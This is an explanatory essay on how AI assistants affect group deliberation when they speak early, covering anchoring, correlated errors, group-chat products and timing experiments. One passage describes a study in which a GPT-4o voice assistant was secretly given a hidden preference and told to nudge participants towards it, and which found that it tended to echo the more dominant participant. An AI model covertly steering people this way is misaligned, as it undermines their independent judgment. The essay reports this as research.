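# How AI assistants should behave when they speak early in group deliberation

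## Speaking early in a group, and where AI assistants now do it

Group deliberation is discussion in which people exchange reasons before settling a question together, as committees, juries, project teams and online forums do. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have long studied how much the first person to speak influences the group's conclusion. AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude now take part in group chats, team channels and comment threads, where they can post a full answer within seconds, before anyone else has thought about the question.

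Suppose five members of a town committee have 100,000 pounds to divide between a library, a park and road repairs. In a group chat that includes an assistant, the chair asks how they should split the money, and nobody has answered yet. The assistant could propose 50,000 pounds for the library, 30,000 for the park and 20,000 for the roads, with a sentence of reasons for each. It could list relevant facts without proposing a split, such as the cost of mending the library roof, the number of people who used the park last summer and the streets that drew the most complaints. Or it could ask each member to write down a split before reading anybody else's.

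Any of these would be the first message in the chat, but they differ greatly in how much of an answer they give. The proposal gives the committee three numbers to argue about. The list doesn't suggest a split, though opening it with a leaking roof favours the library. The request for written splits settles only how the discussion will begin.

### Early and prominent

An early voice is a participant who contributes before most others have stated a view. In a committee of five, the assistant is an early voice as long as no more than two members have said what they would do with the money. Prominence is how noticeable a contribution is, regardless of when it is made. A contribution can be prominent because it is pinned, placed at the top, very long, repeated or read aloud. If the assistant posts its proposed split of the money first, forty later messages can still push it off the screen and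 make it obscure, while a split it posts last can be prominent because the chair pins it.

On the social network X, an AI assistant can reply early in a public thread and still reach few people. Users there can call Grok, xAI's assistant, into a thread by typing its handle. They can also write Community Notes, short corrections that X shows on the post itself once contributors with differing rating histories rate them helpful. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) compared the two using data from March to May 2025. Grok replied a median of 2.68 minutes after a user called it, while the first helpful note appeared a median of 21 hours after the original post. Yet the median Grok reply drew 44 impressions and no likes, reposts or replies, probably because most replies sat inside existing threads. The number of times users called Grok on a post did not predict whether the post later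 received a helpful note. This is consistent with few people seeing the replies, though the data cannot show how the replies affected those who read them.

Grok was early only compared with the notes. Users called it a median of 5.18 hours after the thread began. *Grok in the Wild*, by Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, sampled exchanges from August to November 2025 and found a median gap of 7.8 hours. By then, most readers had probably moved on. The posts that opened those threads had a median of 39,304 views, while half of Grok's replies had 20 or fewer after two days. An assistant that responds quickly will speak early only if someone calls it early or if it can speak unasked.

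### What a first message can do

Anchoring is the influence of a first number, option or framing on later judgments. Once the assistant writes 50,000 pounds for the library, the members may argue over 45,000 or 55,000 and never consider 20,000. The three headings can also anchor the discussion if they keep anyone from suggesting that the committee save part of the money.

Some of this pull may be deserved. If the assistant's message includes a roofer's quotation for 48,000 pounds, the members ought to move towards it. Undue anchoring is influence that comes from a contribution's position or prominence and exceeds what its evidence warrants. Suppose the committee gives the library 47,000 pounds when the assistant's message comes first and 35,000 when the identical message comes last. The evidence is the same both times, so it cannot explain the 12,000-pound gap. This is path dependence, which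 means that the outcome depends on the order of contributions even when their content is the same. The gap alone does not show which figure is better, because a message that arrives last may get less weight than it deserves. Calling the anchoring undue also requires some idea of what the evidence supports.

In an information cascade, people each follow earlier choices and so stop revealing what they know themselves. One member leans towards the roads but sees the assistant's split with a colleague's approval beneath it, and approves it too. The next member sees more agreement and has even less reason to object. The chat ends with five approvals that may be based on little more than the opening message.

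The loss is greatest when the members know different things. Suppose everyone has heard about the library roof, so the library looks like the obvious choice. Only one member knows that the insurer will pay for the roof. Another alone knows that the county will pay to resurface the worst road, and a third that a charity will match whatever the committee spends on the park. Together, those facts favour the park. Psychologists call a task like this a hidden profile, meaning that the best option becomes clear only if members pool facts that each holds alone. An assistant that has read only the committee's papers knows none of the three facts, and a cascade would keep members from sharing them in the chat.

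A facilitator is a participant who manages the discussion by summarizing, asking questions and giving people turns to speak, without arguing for an option. The request for written splits is an example of facilitation. Human facilitators do similar work in deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced materials and moderated discussion, and then survey them again to see how their views have changed.

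Steering is a measurable change in groups' decisions caused by the assistant's presence or wording. It can be unintentional, and a facilitator can do it just as an advocate can. For example, asking "How much does the library need?" may lead to a different budget than asking "How should we split the money?" To detect steering, a researcher would need to compare the sums chosen by many similar committees, some with the assistant and some without, or some with each wording.

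### Chats, channels and comment threads

OpenAI opened group chats in ChatGPT on 13 November 2025, as a pilot in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, and a week later began to extend them to logged-in users worldwide. A user could share an invitation link with up to twenty people. According to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025), the company had taught the model to follow the conversation and judge from context when to respond and when to stay quiet. Users could ask for a reply by mentioning ChatGPT by name. OpenAI recommended the feature for group decisions, such as finding a restaurant to suit everyone or settling a friendly debate with "an impartial referee", who, unlike a facilitator, gives rulings. But members could write standing instructions for each chat, so a committee could have told the assistant to wait until everybody had written.

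The product was short-lived. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody could create or join a group chat from 9 July 2026, and existing chats would later become read-only. OpenAI gave simplicity as its reason and said it still wanted ChatGPT to become more collaborative.

By then Anthropic had its own workplace assistant, Claude Tag, which launched on 23 June 2026 and works in Slack, a program in which teams talk in shared channels. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026), each channel has one Claude that deals with everybody, so one person can pick up where another left off. Cat Wu, a head of product at Anthropic, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that "everyone can see it, and everyone can jump in" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, a tool that works like a virtual employee*). Claude Tag also has an "ambient" mode, in which it posts unasked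 to pass on information from other channels and follow up threads that have gone quiet.

At first, a small classifier, a program that sorts messages, read each new message by itself and made a yes-or-no decision about whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) describes the system that replaced it in August. Claude now reads the channel as a whole and chooses among a short reply, longer work in a thread, an addition to work already under way, and silence. Short replies are for answers that are verifiable and new to the channel. In the committee's chat, the cost of the roof would qualify, but a proposed split would not, because nobody can verify that the library deserves half. A longer analysis in a thread might still propose a split.

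Anthropic grades these choices on principles such as how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person is better suited to respond. Those examples do not include whether the members have formed their own views. The third comes closest, because a member who knows about the insurer is better suited than Claude to speak about the roof, but Claude would have to know that such a member exists.

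People in the channel have some control. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* describes unprompted replies to channel messages as normal behaviour and explains how any member can limit Claude to messages that mention it. Anthropic's *Best practices for using @Claude* gives a different default, saying that Claude answers only when tagged until the team tells it otherwise. It suggests that a team may want Claude to answer everything in a busy feedback channel, because people will correct a wrong answer but may never notice a missed question, and to stay mostly quiet in a planning channel. The argument for answering everything works where people can recognise a wrong answer, but nothing marks a lopsided budget as wrong. As of December 2026, Anthropic still sells Claude Tag to business customers, and its *Tag Claude in Slack* advertises that Claude Tag "doesn't wait to be asked".

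In public comment sections, AI text often has influence because of where it is placed. Readers who opened the comments on a Washington Post article in December 2025 saw an AI summary of other readers' reactions first, as Press Watch's *Washington Post readers revolt against Bezos's editorial board* (2025) describes. The newspaper had promised summaries of its subscribers' "dominant takeaways" and AI-generated questions to start conversations, according to Nieman Lab's *The Washington Post is launching an AI heavy subscriber only comments system*. Although such a summary is written after the comments it summarises, new readers see it before any individual comment, so they read what most people think before seeing any of their reasons. YouTube gives its version less prominence. Viewers of some videos can tap a button in the mobile app to see comments sorted into topics with AI summaries, though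 they cannot turn the feature off, according to YouTube's *Explore comment topics*.

Meta has tried several ways of putting its assistant into group conversations. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) announced a test in which Threads users can call the assistant into public posts and replies. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that the test covered five countries, that the assistant's account also published its own posts, and that users could mute its replies but not block the account. Meta was also testing "side chats", which give one member of a group chat a private answer based on the group's discussion, though that member may repeat it to the others. Discover's *AI chatbots are intruding into online communities* reported that in Facebook groups in 2024, Meta AI replied to a question if somebody tagged it or if an hour passed with no response. The second condition gave people an hour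 to respond, and the assistant was the first to answer whenever nobody did.

### One message, many listeners

When one person asks an assistant for advice in private, a colleague who has not seen the answer can still disagree on independent grounds. In a group chat, everyone reads the same message, so any mistake in it reaches them all at once.

Suppose there is a right sum for the library, and each of the five members, thinking alone, would miss it by about 10,000 pounds. Some would be too high and some too low, independently of one another. Their errors partly cancel, so the average of the five misses by about 4,500 pounds (10,000 divided by the square root of 5). Now suppose the assistant posts a figure first and every member moves halfway towards it. The members' contribution to the average's error halves, to about 2,200 pounds. But every member's figure now includes half of the assistant's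 error, which averaging cannot remove. If the assistant's figure is 12,000 pounds too high, it raises the committee's average by 6,000 pounds.

Hearing the number may therefore help or hurt the committee. On these assumptions, it helps if the assistant's error is smaller than σ√(3/n), where σ is the typical error of one member and n is the number of members. The threshold is about 7,700 pounds for five people and about 2,400 for fifty, so the assistant has to be more accurate to help a larger group. In every case the members' figures end up closer together than they would have been, so the committee seems to agree more whether or not it is nearer the truth. Real people will not all move exactly halfway, and experiments are needed to measure how far they do move.

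People also ask an assistant for different things in a group. Mei and colleagues sorted 41,735 exchanges with Grok by use and found that users wanted support for their own argument in 18.9 per cent of them, often against another user. People also asked Grok to rule on claims that several users disputed. In the committee's chat, an answer that helps the member who favours the park also works against the member who favours the roads.

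A single AI model can also influence many groups at once. A chair who favours libraries affects one committee, and the chair in the next town may prefer roads. If one model opens the discussion in a thousand towns and leans slightly towards libraries, the thousand budgets will tend to shift in the same direction, and no committee could detect this from its own chat. AI assistants are already used on that scale. Mei and colleagues counted more than 7.1 million posts calling on Grok in the last week of August 2025.

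People who accept all of this still disagree about what the assistant should do when the chair asks how to split the money. Some think it should wait until the members have stated their own views, so that they share what they know before they see its answer. Others think it should say what it knows at the start, because people who lack relevant facts will deliberate badly even if they think independently. A third group thinks it should guide the discussion by asking questions, managing turns and summarizing, and leave the answer to the members.

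## The view that people should state their own views before the assistant speaks

People who hold this view want the assistant to wait to give its answer until the members have given theirs. After that, it may say everything it knows, disagree with all five members and propose its own division of the money. They argue that the town committee loses little by hearing the proposal ten minutes later, but that if the proposal comes first, nobody will know what the members would have written without it.

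### Why independent errors cancel

How far the errors of separate estimates cancel depends on whether people tend to make the same mistakes. Let s² be the variance of one person's estimate, which measures how widely it scatters, and let n be the number of people. Let r be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if everybody errs identically. The variance of the average is then

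Var = s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

This comes from adding n variances of s² and n(n − 1) covariances of rs², one for each ordered pair of people, and dividing the total by n². Adding people shrinks (1 − r)/n but doesn't change the r before it.

Each member of the town committee misses by about 10,000 pounds, so s² is 100 if we count in thousands. With n = 5 and r = 0, the variance of the average is 20, which gives the typical miss of 4,500 pounds for independent members. With r = 0.5, the variance is 60 and the typical miss is about 7,700 pounds. Adding members would barely help, since a thousand people whose errors correlate at 0.5 do slightly worse than two independent people.

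A first message that everyone reads could cause a correlation that high. If each member again moves halfway to the assistant's figure, and that figure is typically as wrong as a member's, the correlation between their errors is exactly 0.5. Averaging two figures also makes each member more accurate, which lowers s² from 100 to 50, so the variance of the committee's average rises from 20 to 30. It would rise to 60 only if the message made the members more alike without making any of them more accurate. Even at 30, the committee's average is typically further from the truth than before, but members who judge the assistant by whether it helped them personally will approve of it, because each member's own figure is typically closer.

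According to *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020), the usual statistical argument assumes that people are right on average, as well as independent. If all five members think that a new roof costs half of what it does, averaging their estimates preserves the mistake, and an assistant that knows the price would help by speaking. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reached a similar conclusion from a mathematical model, in which the variety of people's initial opinions and their distance from the truth determined whether influence helped or harmed the crowd. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when members know different things and weakest when they all lack the same fact. It also applies more clearly to estimating the cost of a roof than to deciding how much a town should care about its library, a question that may have no correct answer.

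### One model opening many discussions

The formula also applies across committees if each town counts as one estimate and r is the correlation between towns. Suppose that whoever speaks first in each of a thousand towns shifts the library's budget by 6,000 pounds. If a different chair speaks first in each town, most of the shifts cancel out and the combined budgets are off by about 190,000 pounds. The error grows to 6 million pounds if the same assistant speaks first in every town and favours libraries.

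Having towns use different companies' assistants may help less than it seems. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events that people had already forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting site. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as typical of human forecasters. By the formula, averaging the three models leaves 85 per cent of the error variance of a single model, whereas averaging three independent forecasters would leave 33 per cent.

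Newer models have replaced all three, but greater accuracy may not make their answers more varied. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Their wrong answers matched more often when both models were more accurate, even if they came from different companies.

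Both figures probably overstate how much the models copy one another's faults, because some wrong answers tempt everybody. Also, if two forecasters each give an event a 50 per cent chance, they miss by the same amount whatever happens, so unpredictable events raise the correlation in Spiro's data. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that any measure of excess agreement depends on what one assumes independent answers would look like and on which models and questions one includes. However, *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) found a similar lack of variety in groups of models that discussed a question among themselves. The models' starting views were about a third as diverse as those in human groups, and mixing model families raised this only to about half.

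It is less clear that people absorb the shared errors. Spiro looked at 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts did move towards the forecasts the models would give, but no more than expected from people learning how events were turning out. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. Metaculus forecasters as a group were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow the models.

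Chess players have more reason than forecasters to defer to AI, because chess programs play better than they do. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, and their opening moves became more alike. A committee that knows little about roofing is probably more like the chess players than the forecasters. Having the assistant wait would protect against members' views becoming more alike only if they keep some of their own view after it speaks.

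### Having reasons of one's own

A member who has worked out why the park needs 40,000 pounds can check the assistant's proposal against those reasons, and can explain the budget to an angry resident without saying that it came from the assistant. Someone who hasn't thought about it can only judge whether the proposal sounds sensible, and a fluent proposal nearly always does. Supporters of waiting therefore value members' first answers even when they are poor, because writing them prepares members to judge the assistant's proposal.

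Advice can also hide that someone has no view. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants without a bonus for accuracy declined to answer 35 per cent of the time without AI advice and 1 per cent of the time with it. Saying "I don't know" is useful in a group. If one member admits to not knowing what the road repairs will cost, the member who knows about the county's offer has a reason to mention it.

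People who think first sometimes produce better work. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) found that people working alone wrote better essays if they began without AI, but only when they had plenty of time. It is more doubtful that thinking first makes people better judges of advice. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI tool's findings together with the image. The others had to record a provisional diagnosis first, which they could revise after seeing the tool's findings.

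The radiologists who answered first took no longer over their work and agreed with the tool less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing that the tool's diagnosis differed from theirs. Since the tool was more accurate than the radiologists, some of this independence was stubbornness. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same problem in earlier research, where experts who decided first used AI advice less even when the AI was more accurate than they were. To benefit from both independent judgment and AI advice, a committee would need to let members abandon their first answers without embarrassment.

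### How a group can keep its first answers independent

The simplest rule is that the assistant says nothing until somebody asks it to speak. Users could write such a rule into ChatGPT's group chats, and they can still limit Claude Tag to messages that mention it. But one member can ask the assistant before the other four have formed their views, and in the town committee the chair's opening question might count as asking. To avoid influencing the others, the assistant would have to respond to an early request by asking for their views first, or by saying that it has a proposal and will post it once everybody has written.

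A stricter method is to have everyone answer in private. Each member could send a proposed split of the money to the assistant, which would post all five at once, word for word. This lowers the risk of an information cascade, because members commit to a view before seeing anyone else's. The assistant could also help each member think the question through beforehand, though this would give it an early influence on their answers.

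In the nominal group technique, an older method built on private answers, members sit together and write down their ideas in silence. They then read the ideas out in turn while someone lists them, discuss the list to make sure everyone understands it, and vote or rank the options privately. The discussion is the weak point, because even mildly negative remarks can significantly change the final vote. An assistant's comments at that stage could do the same.

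The Delphi method replaces the meeting with rounds of anonymous judgments. *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* (Bolger, Rowe and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Each panellist sends a judgment to a facilitator, who returns the group's average or median, sometimes with people's reasons. The panellists then answer again, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much. The facilitator then combines the final answers. Anonymity makes it easier to back down, which might have helped the radiologists. The assistant could make its proposal in the second round, after the panel has recorded its own figure.

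Bolger and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people made forecasts, saw other opinions and could then revise their forecasts. The set-up did not require real groups to interact. The number of opinions people saw affected how often they changed their forecasts, but not how much the changes improved them. Keeping first answers private preserves the information in them, but people may still use it badly in later rounds.

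In the stepladder technique, two people begin a discussion and the others join one at a time. Each newcomer presents a solution before hearing what the others think, and then the group talks. It makes no final decision until everyone has joined. *The Stepladder Technique* (Rogelberg, Barnes-Farrell and Lowe, 1992) compared 15 four-person groups that used this method with 15 whose members all started together. The groups ranked 12 items from a crashed aeroplane by their value for surviving a winter, and the researchers scored the rankings against those of experts. The stepladder groups ranked the items better, and 56 per cent of them beat their best member's solo ranking, compared with 13 per cent of the ordinary groups.

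Rogelberg and O'Connor (1998), in *Extending the Stepladder Technique*, repeated the comparison with 26 stepladder groups and 26 ordinary groups, and let the stepladder groups set the length of each step. The stepladder groups averaged 59.1 and the ordinary groups 53.7, where 100 was a perfect ranking. Stepladder groups beat their best member 62 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for ordinary groups. They also spent much longer on the task, 88 person-minutes against 50. Time alone probably doesn't explain the result, because ordinary groups that talked for longer did no better than those that talked briefly.

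The members of the ordinary groups had also ranked the items alone before they met, and they brought a copy of their ranking into the room, so private first answers were not enough to produce the gain. In the stepladder groups, each newcomer also had to say what they thought before hearing the others. An assistant that collects private answers therefore has a reason to show them to the group, since members may never mention what is in their notes.

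Later tests make the technique look less dependable. *Using the stepladder technique to improve team performance* found better decisions among 40 groups of management students, but *Does the Stepladder Technique improve group decision making?* (Winquist and Franz, 2008) reported a series of failed replications. *The Influences of Communication Media and Decision-Making Technique on Team Decision Outcomes* (Foster and Coovert, 1997) is probably the most relevant study for group chats. In it, 80 teams of four did a similar exercise set in a desert, half in person and half by computer. On a scale where lower is better, the stepladder teams that met in person scored 45.0 and the ordinary ones 49.7, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the teams on computers, the scores were 49.2 and 50.6, which is no real difference. The technique may therefore help people who meet in person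 but not people in a group chat. Nearly all the tests also used puzzles with an expert answer, so their results may not apply to decisions without one, such as how to set a budget.

### Two trials with AI in the group

Johnson, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her*, studied what happens when people control whether an assistant joins them. They built a voice assistant called Lisa on GPT-4o and put it into video calls with 18 pairs of people who already knew each other. The pairs played consultants to a school and had three discussions of 12 to 15 minutes each, about new pizzas, a course on global citizenship and the layout of a school on Mars. Each person received a starting preference. Lisa also had a preference, hidden from the participants, and instructions to nudge them towards it.

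Every pair tried three arrangements. In the first, Lisa sat at the virtual table and could speak whenever there was a pause. In the second, Lisa waited at the edge of the screen and could only raise a hand until somebody invited it in. In the third, Lisa was not on the call, but each person could visit it in a private room.

When Lisa had to wait for an invitation, the pairs often came up with ideas themselves first, and Lisa then mostly reworked them. When Lisa took part from the start, it supplied far more of the new ideas and the people built on them. This is what supporters of waiting would predict, but the wait was often short. Most participants noticed Lisa's raised hand and invited it in sooner than they had meant to, several of them out of curiosity. Most pairs then let it stay for the rest of the discussion, since sending it out would have meant negotiating with their partner. A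 rule of waiting for an invitation would work better without the raised hand, because signaling a wish to speak already interrupts the discussion.

The private rooms let people think alone, but they also hid Lisa's influence. One pair had agreed that students should have cultural experiences. After a private talk with Lisa about a Japanese tea ceremony, one of them returned and suggested tying the ceremony to trade routes, and trade shaped the rest of the conversation. Participants also used the rooms to collect arguments against each other.

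Participants rated how much Lisa had influenced their decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the three arrangements. With 18 pairs, the study could easily have missed a difference. Ratings are also a poor measure of influence that people do not notice, as with the tea ceremony. Because each arrangement changed both how visible Lisa was and how much control people had over it, the study cannot separate their effects. It supports the claim that waiting changes who supplies the ideas, but does not show whether waiting changes what people decide.

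In *From Individual Prompts to Collective Intelligence*, Qadir and Khan (2026) describe a classroom trial at Qatar University, where they taught two 50-minute sessions in each of two engineering courses. Students first thought alone, then wrote questions in pairs and sorted them in groups of four or five. Each group waited until after this to ask ChatGPT or a similar assistant to summarise several perspectives on one of their questions. The groups then drew a diagram that led from technical facts to their ethical consequences, and asked the assistant again about what they had left out.

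Of the 140 students who filled in the questionnaire, 49 per cent said that the timing of AI consultation makes a "big difference" to learning, and another 41 per cent said that it sometimes matters. Half preferred group work with AI to the other ways of learning on offer, and 29 per cent preferred using AI alone. These answers are weak evidence that the order worked. Every group followed the same order, so the students had no AI-first session to compare it with, and the trial had no control group or test of what they learned. Their teachers had also told them why human reasoning should come first, so it is unsurprising that many agreed. The trial does show that a group can follow this sequence in an ordinary class, and that an assistant can be useful after people have thought.

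### Does waiting hand the first word to the boss?

If the assistant stays quiet, someone else will speak first, and in most committees that will be the chair or the most confident member. Bolger and colleagues cite research in which the most dogmatic or dominant members swayed a group more than the most knowledgeable members. An assistant has no career to protect, and its opening message might give a junior member something to point to when disagreeing with the chair.

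If the assistant merely waits until someone mentions it, the chair may write "I'm thinking 60,000 for the library" and the other four will start from that figure. Supporters of waiting have to accept this objection and ask for more than silence. If all five members send in their figures privately and see them at the same moment, nobody goes first, and the chair's 60,000 appears next to a junior member's 20,000. Leaving the names off would protect the junior member further.

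The stepladder experiments suggest that going first matters less when everyone else must also speak before listening. Rogelberg and O'Connor measured each person's influence by how close the group's final ranking was to that person's own. The two people who began the discussion had no significantly greater influence than those who joined third or fourth. The members with the best solo rankings did have significantly more influence, with rankings an average of 23 points from the group's, compared with 34 for the other members. In the ordinary groups, the best members had no more influence than anybody else. But the participants were students placed in random order, and none of them was another's boss. When one member has authority over another, as when a newcomer has to present a budget to the mayor, the newcomer may guess what the mayor wants to hear.

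An early assistant also does not reliably counter a dominant person. In the study by Johnson and colleagues, Lisa tended to affirm the participant with the stronger preferences, because that person's views took up more of the conversation. Some of these participants noticed and softened their position so that their partner would not feel outnumbered. An assistant that speaks first has no conversation to echo, but if the chair has typed a leading question, the chair's framing is the only one it has. Waiting for five written answers would give it five other views to work from.

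## The view that the assistant should say what it knows at the start

The members' five independent answers, which supporters of waiting want to protect, may all rest on the same mistake. Suppose the town committee's papers include a surveyor's report that no member has opened. According to the report, the park's footbridge will have to close unless the town spends 25,000 pounds on it. If the assistant has read the report and waits, five people will divide the money as though the bridge were sound. Supporters of speaking at the start want the assistant to mention the bridge in its first message. Some would limit it to facts, while others would also let it propose how to divide the money if its judgment on the question is good enough.

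### Why they want the facts first

Members who know about the bridge from the start can ask who uses it and whether the county would share the cost. If they learn of it only after defending 60,000 pounds for the library, they have to back down to use the information. Supporters of speaking first expect committee members to be at least as stubborn as the veterinary radiologists who diagnosed before seeing the AI tool's findings, because committee members give their first answers in front of one another.

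The assistant's silence can also affect the decision. Because the members know that the assistant has read the papers, they may take its silence as agreement if one of them writes that the park needs nothing this year. And if the committee would have paid for the bridge had it known what the assistant knew, the silence has changed where 25,000 pounds goes, just as a proposal could have. Supporters of waiting can answer that a ten-minute delay withholds nothing in the end. That is true of a meeting where everyone stays, but less so of a group chat, where three members may post their figures and not look again until the next day.

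### Where the claim about early help comes from

Jannach, Delić and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Group Recommender Systems in the Era of Generative AI*, reviewed software that helps groups choose things such as films or places to visit. They reported that a chatbot's help was most effective early in a discussion, and suggested that an assistant that speaks unasked may do best to speak then. They cited two papers by Necdet Gurkan and Bei Yan for this, both describing the same experiment.

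In that experiment, which Yan and Gurkan (2023) first reported in *It depends on the timing*, 47 teams of four met on Zoom to rank five energy drinks by likely profit. The full case had 25 pieces of information, but each member had only 14, so teams had to pool what they knew. Members read alone for ten minutes and then talked for fifteen. A chatbot that a researcher secretly operated posted three important facts two minutes apart, starting either at the beginning of the discussion or halfway through. Teams that got the facts early averaged 8.24 out of 12, and teams that got them late averaged 6.54.

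Gurkan and Yan (2023), in *Chatbot Catalysts*, analysed the recordings of the same teams and reported slightly different scores, 8.16 and 6.57 (p = 0.03). Members of the early teams differed more from one another in what they talked about. Early teams also did more with the information, for example by asking about a fact or combining it with another. Nearly all of this difference arose in the first half of the discussion. The researchers think that members copied the chatbot, sharing their own facts after seeing it share some. A third, shorter paper, Gurkan and Yan's *Early Chatbot Assistance Can Enhance Team Decision-Making*, appears to describe the same experiment.

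The result gives this view some support, but it is narrower than the review suggests. Every team had a chatbot, so the experiment shows that early facts worked better than late ones, but not that either worked better than having no chatbot. The late teams received their last fact with three and a half minutes left, compared with eleven for the early teams, and may have run out of time to use it. The chatbot shared true facts that the researchers had picked for their importance, and it never proposed a ranking. The members had also studied the case alone before the chatbot spoke. Someone who thinks the assistant should wait could accept all of this and ask only that members write down a ranking at the end of their ten minutes of reading.

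A larger experiment supports early help on a different kind of task. In *Too Late to Prune*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave 148 three-person teams 40 minutes to design a product, such as a combination of shoes and a map. Some teams could consult an AI model during the 15 minutes for collecting ideas, and others only during the next 15, while they chose and developed ideas. Expert raters gave the early group 4.88 on average, the late group 4.52 and teams without AI 4.39. Teams with AI throughout did as well as the early group.

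Huang and colleagues argue that the important thing is for an idea to arrive before the team narrows its list. Teams that used AI early had about 20 ideas to choose from and discarded most of them, while teams without AI had 4. Ideas that arrived later often went into the final document with little comparison with alternatives. This suggests that an assistant should offer its options before the committee settles on two or three. However, the early teams wrote down an average of 1.3 ideas of their own, compared with 3.9 for teams without AI. The model in this experiment answered only the member who asked it, so no team had to read its ideas before thinking.

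Two other studies suggest that early advice has more effect partly because people are readier to take it. In *Improving Human Deception Detection Using Algorithmic Feedback*, people watched videos of game show contestants and guessed whether they would cooperate. An algorithm that guessed better than people flagged some of the videos, and viewers relied on the flags significantly more when they saw them before the video than after. In the two experiments in *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams made predictions. Early advice led to better decisions because teams adopted it more readily, but they also put less effort into working out together what drove the outcomes. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made their decisions worse.

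Other evidence favours a later start. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, physicians who received AI advice after making an initial diagnosis did best, followed by those who received it with the patient's information, and then those who received none. The physicians who diagnosed first were better at telling correct from incorrect advice. Unlike the radiologists, they also gained more from good advice that contradicted them. Fisher (2017) found in *An ounce of prevention or a pound of cure?* that groups pooled more of the critical information when an intervention came during their discussion than before the task. But Fisher studied formal interventions in how groups work, which are closer to facilitation than to an assistant supplying a missing fact.

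### When following the assistant is learning

Critics may call it anchoring if the committee moves towards the assistant's figure. Supporters of speaking first reply that people ought to move towards a better-informed source. Jason Collins, who writes about behavioural science, defends a similar position in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (2025). He starts from the best-known anchoring experiment, in which Tversky and Kahneman spun a rigged wheel and asked people what share of African countries belonged to the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 estimated 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. Any movement towards the wheel's number was a mistake because it held no information about Africa, but advice from an AI system usually does contain relevant information, which makes some movement towards it sensible.

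Collins applies this to two experiments by Rastogi and colleagues, who asked online workers to predict whether students would pass a class. The researchers told the workers that an AI model was 85 per cent accurate and chose practice questions on which it was that accurate. In the second experiment, its real accuracy was about 60 per cent. When the model was wrong, workers who saw its predictions did worse than workers who had no model, which the researchers attributed to anchoring bias. Collins objects that the workers had good reason to believe the model. They also did much better than the unaided workers when it was right, so the two groups were about equally accurate overall. They would have had to ignore the model entirely to lose nothing when it was wrong, and they would then have given up that gain.

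He thinks people more often move too little toward the AI's answer than too much. In one experiment he re-analysed, participants who could change ten of a statistical model's forecasts made them less accurate. He also cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone, except on creative tasks. The review is weaker support than the experiment, because in some of its studies the person did better alone than the AI did, and where the AI did better, people may have followed it often enough but on the wrong questions.

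Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, show how to tell these failures apart. They look at cases where the person and the AI disagree, and define reliance as the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. Let R be the score of an ideal decision-maker who always picks whichever of the two is more likely to be right. Let M be the best score possible for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did, and let B be the participants' actual score. Then

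R − B = (R − M) + (M − B),

where R − M is the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely, and M − B is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. When they applied this to an experiment with multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test, participants had followed the AI too often, but R − M was very small. Most of the loss came from M − B. Telling these people to trust the AI less would hardly have helped them, because they needed to know which of its answers to doubt.

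To show undue anchoring, a study has to establish what people would have answered without the assistant, as well as that they moved towards its answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts results by whether the person's first answer and the AI's advice were right. Someone who drops a right answer for wrong advice has relied on the AI too much, and someone who keeps a wrong answer despite right advice has relied on it too little. Rastogi and colleagues emphasised the harm from wrong advice, but a fair test would also count the gains from right advice. Asking people for a first answer can make them stick to it, so a separate group that never hears from the assistant is a better comparison when testing an assistant that speaks first.

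The study should also vary how reliable the assistant is and tell participants how reliable it is. People who are learning will move further towards a source that is right 80 per cent of the time than one that is right 55 per cent of the time, and won't move towards a number they know to be random, whereas people who are anchored will. A test for path dependence should give the groups that get the message last enough time to use it. Even then, a difference between the groups would not prove bias, because order can matter among rational people who draw conclusions from what earlier speakers said. The researchers would have to compare both groups' answers with what the evidence supported.

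### What five members can add to a better-informed assistant

Suppose the committee has to judge whether the footbridge will last another winter. Each of the five members is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. A majority of them is right if three, four or five are right, which has probability

10(0.6³)(0.4²) + 5(0.6⁴)(0.4) + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

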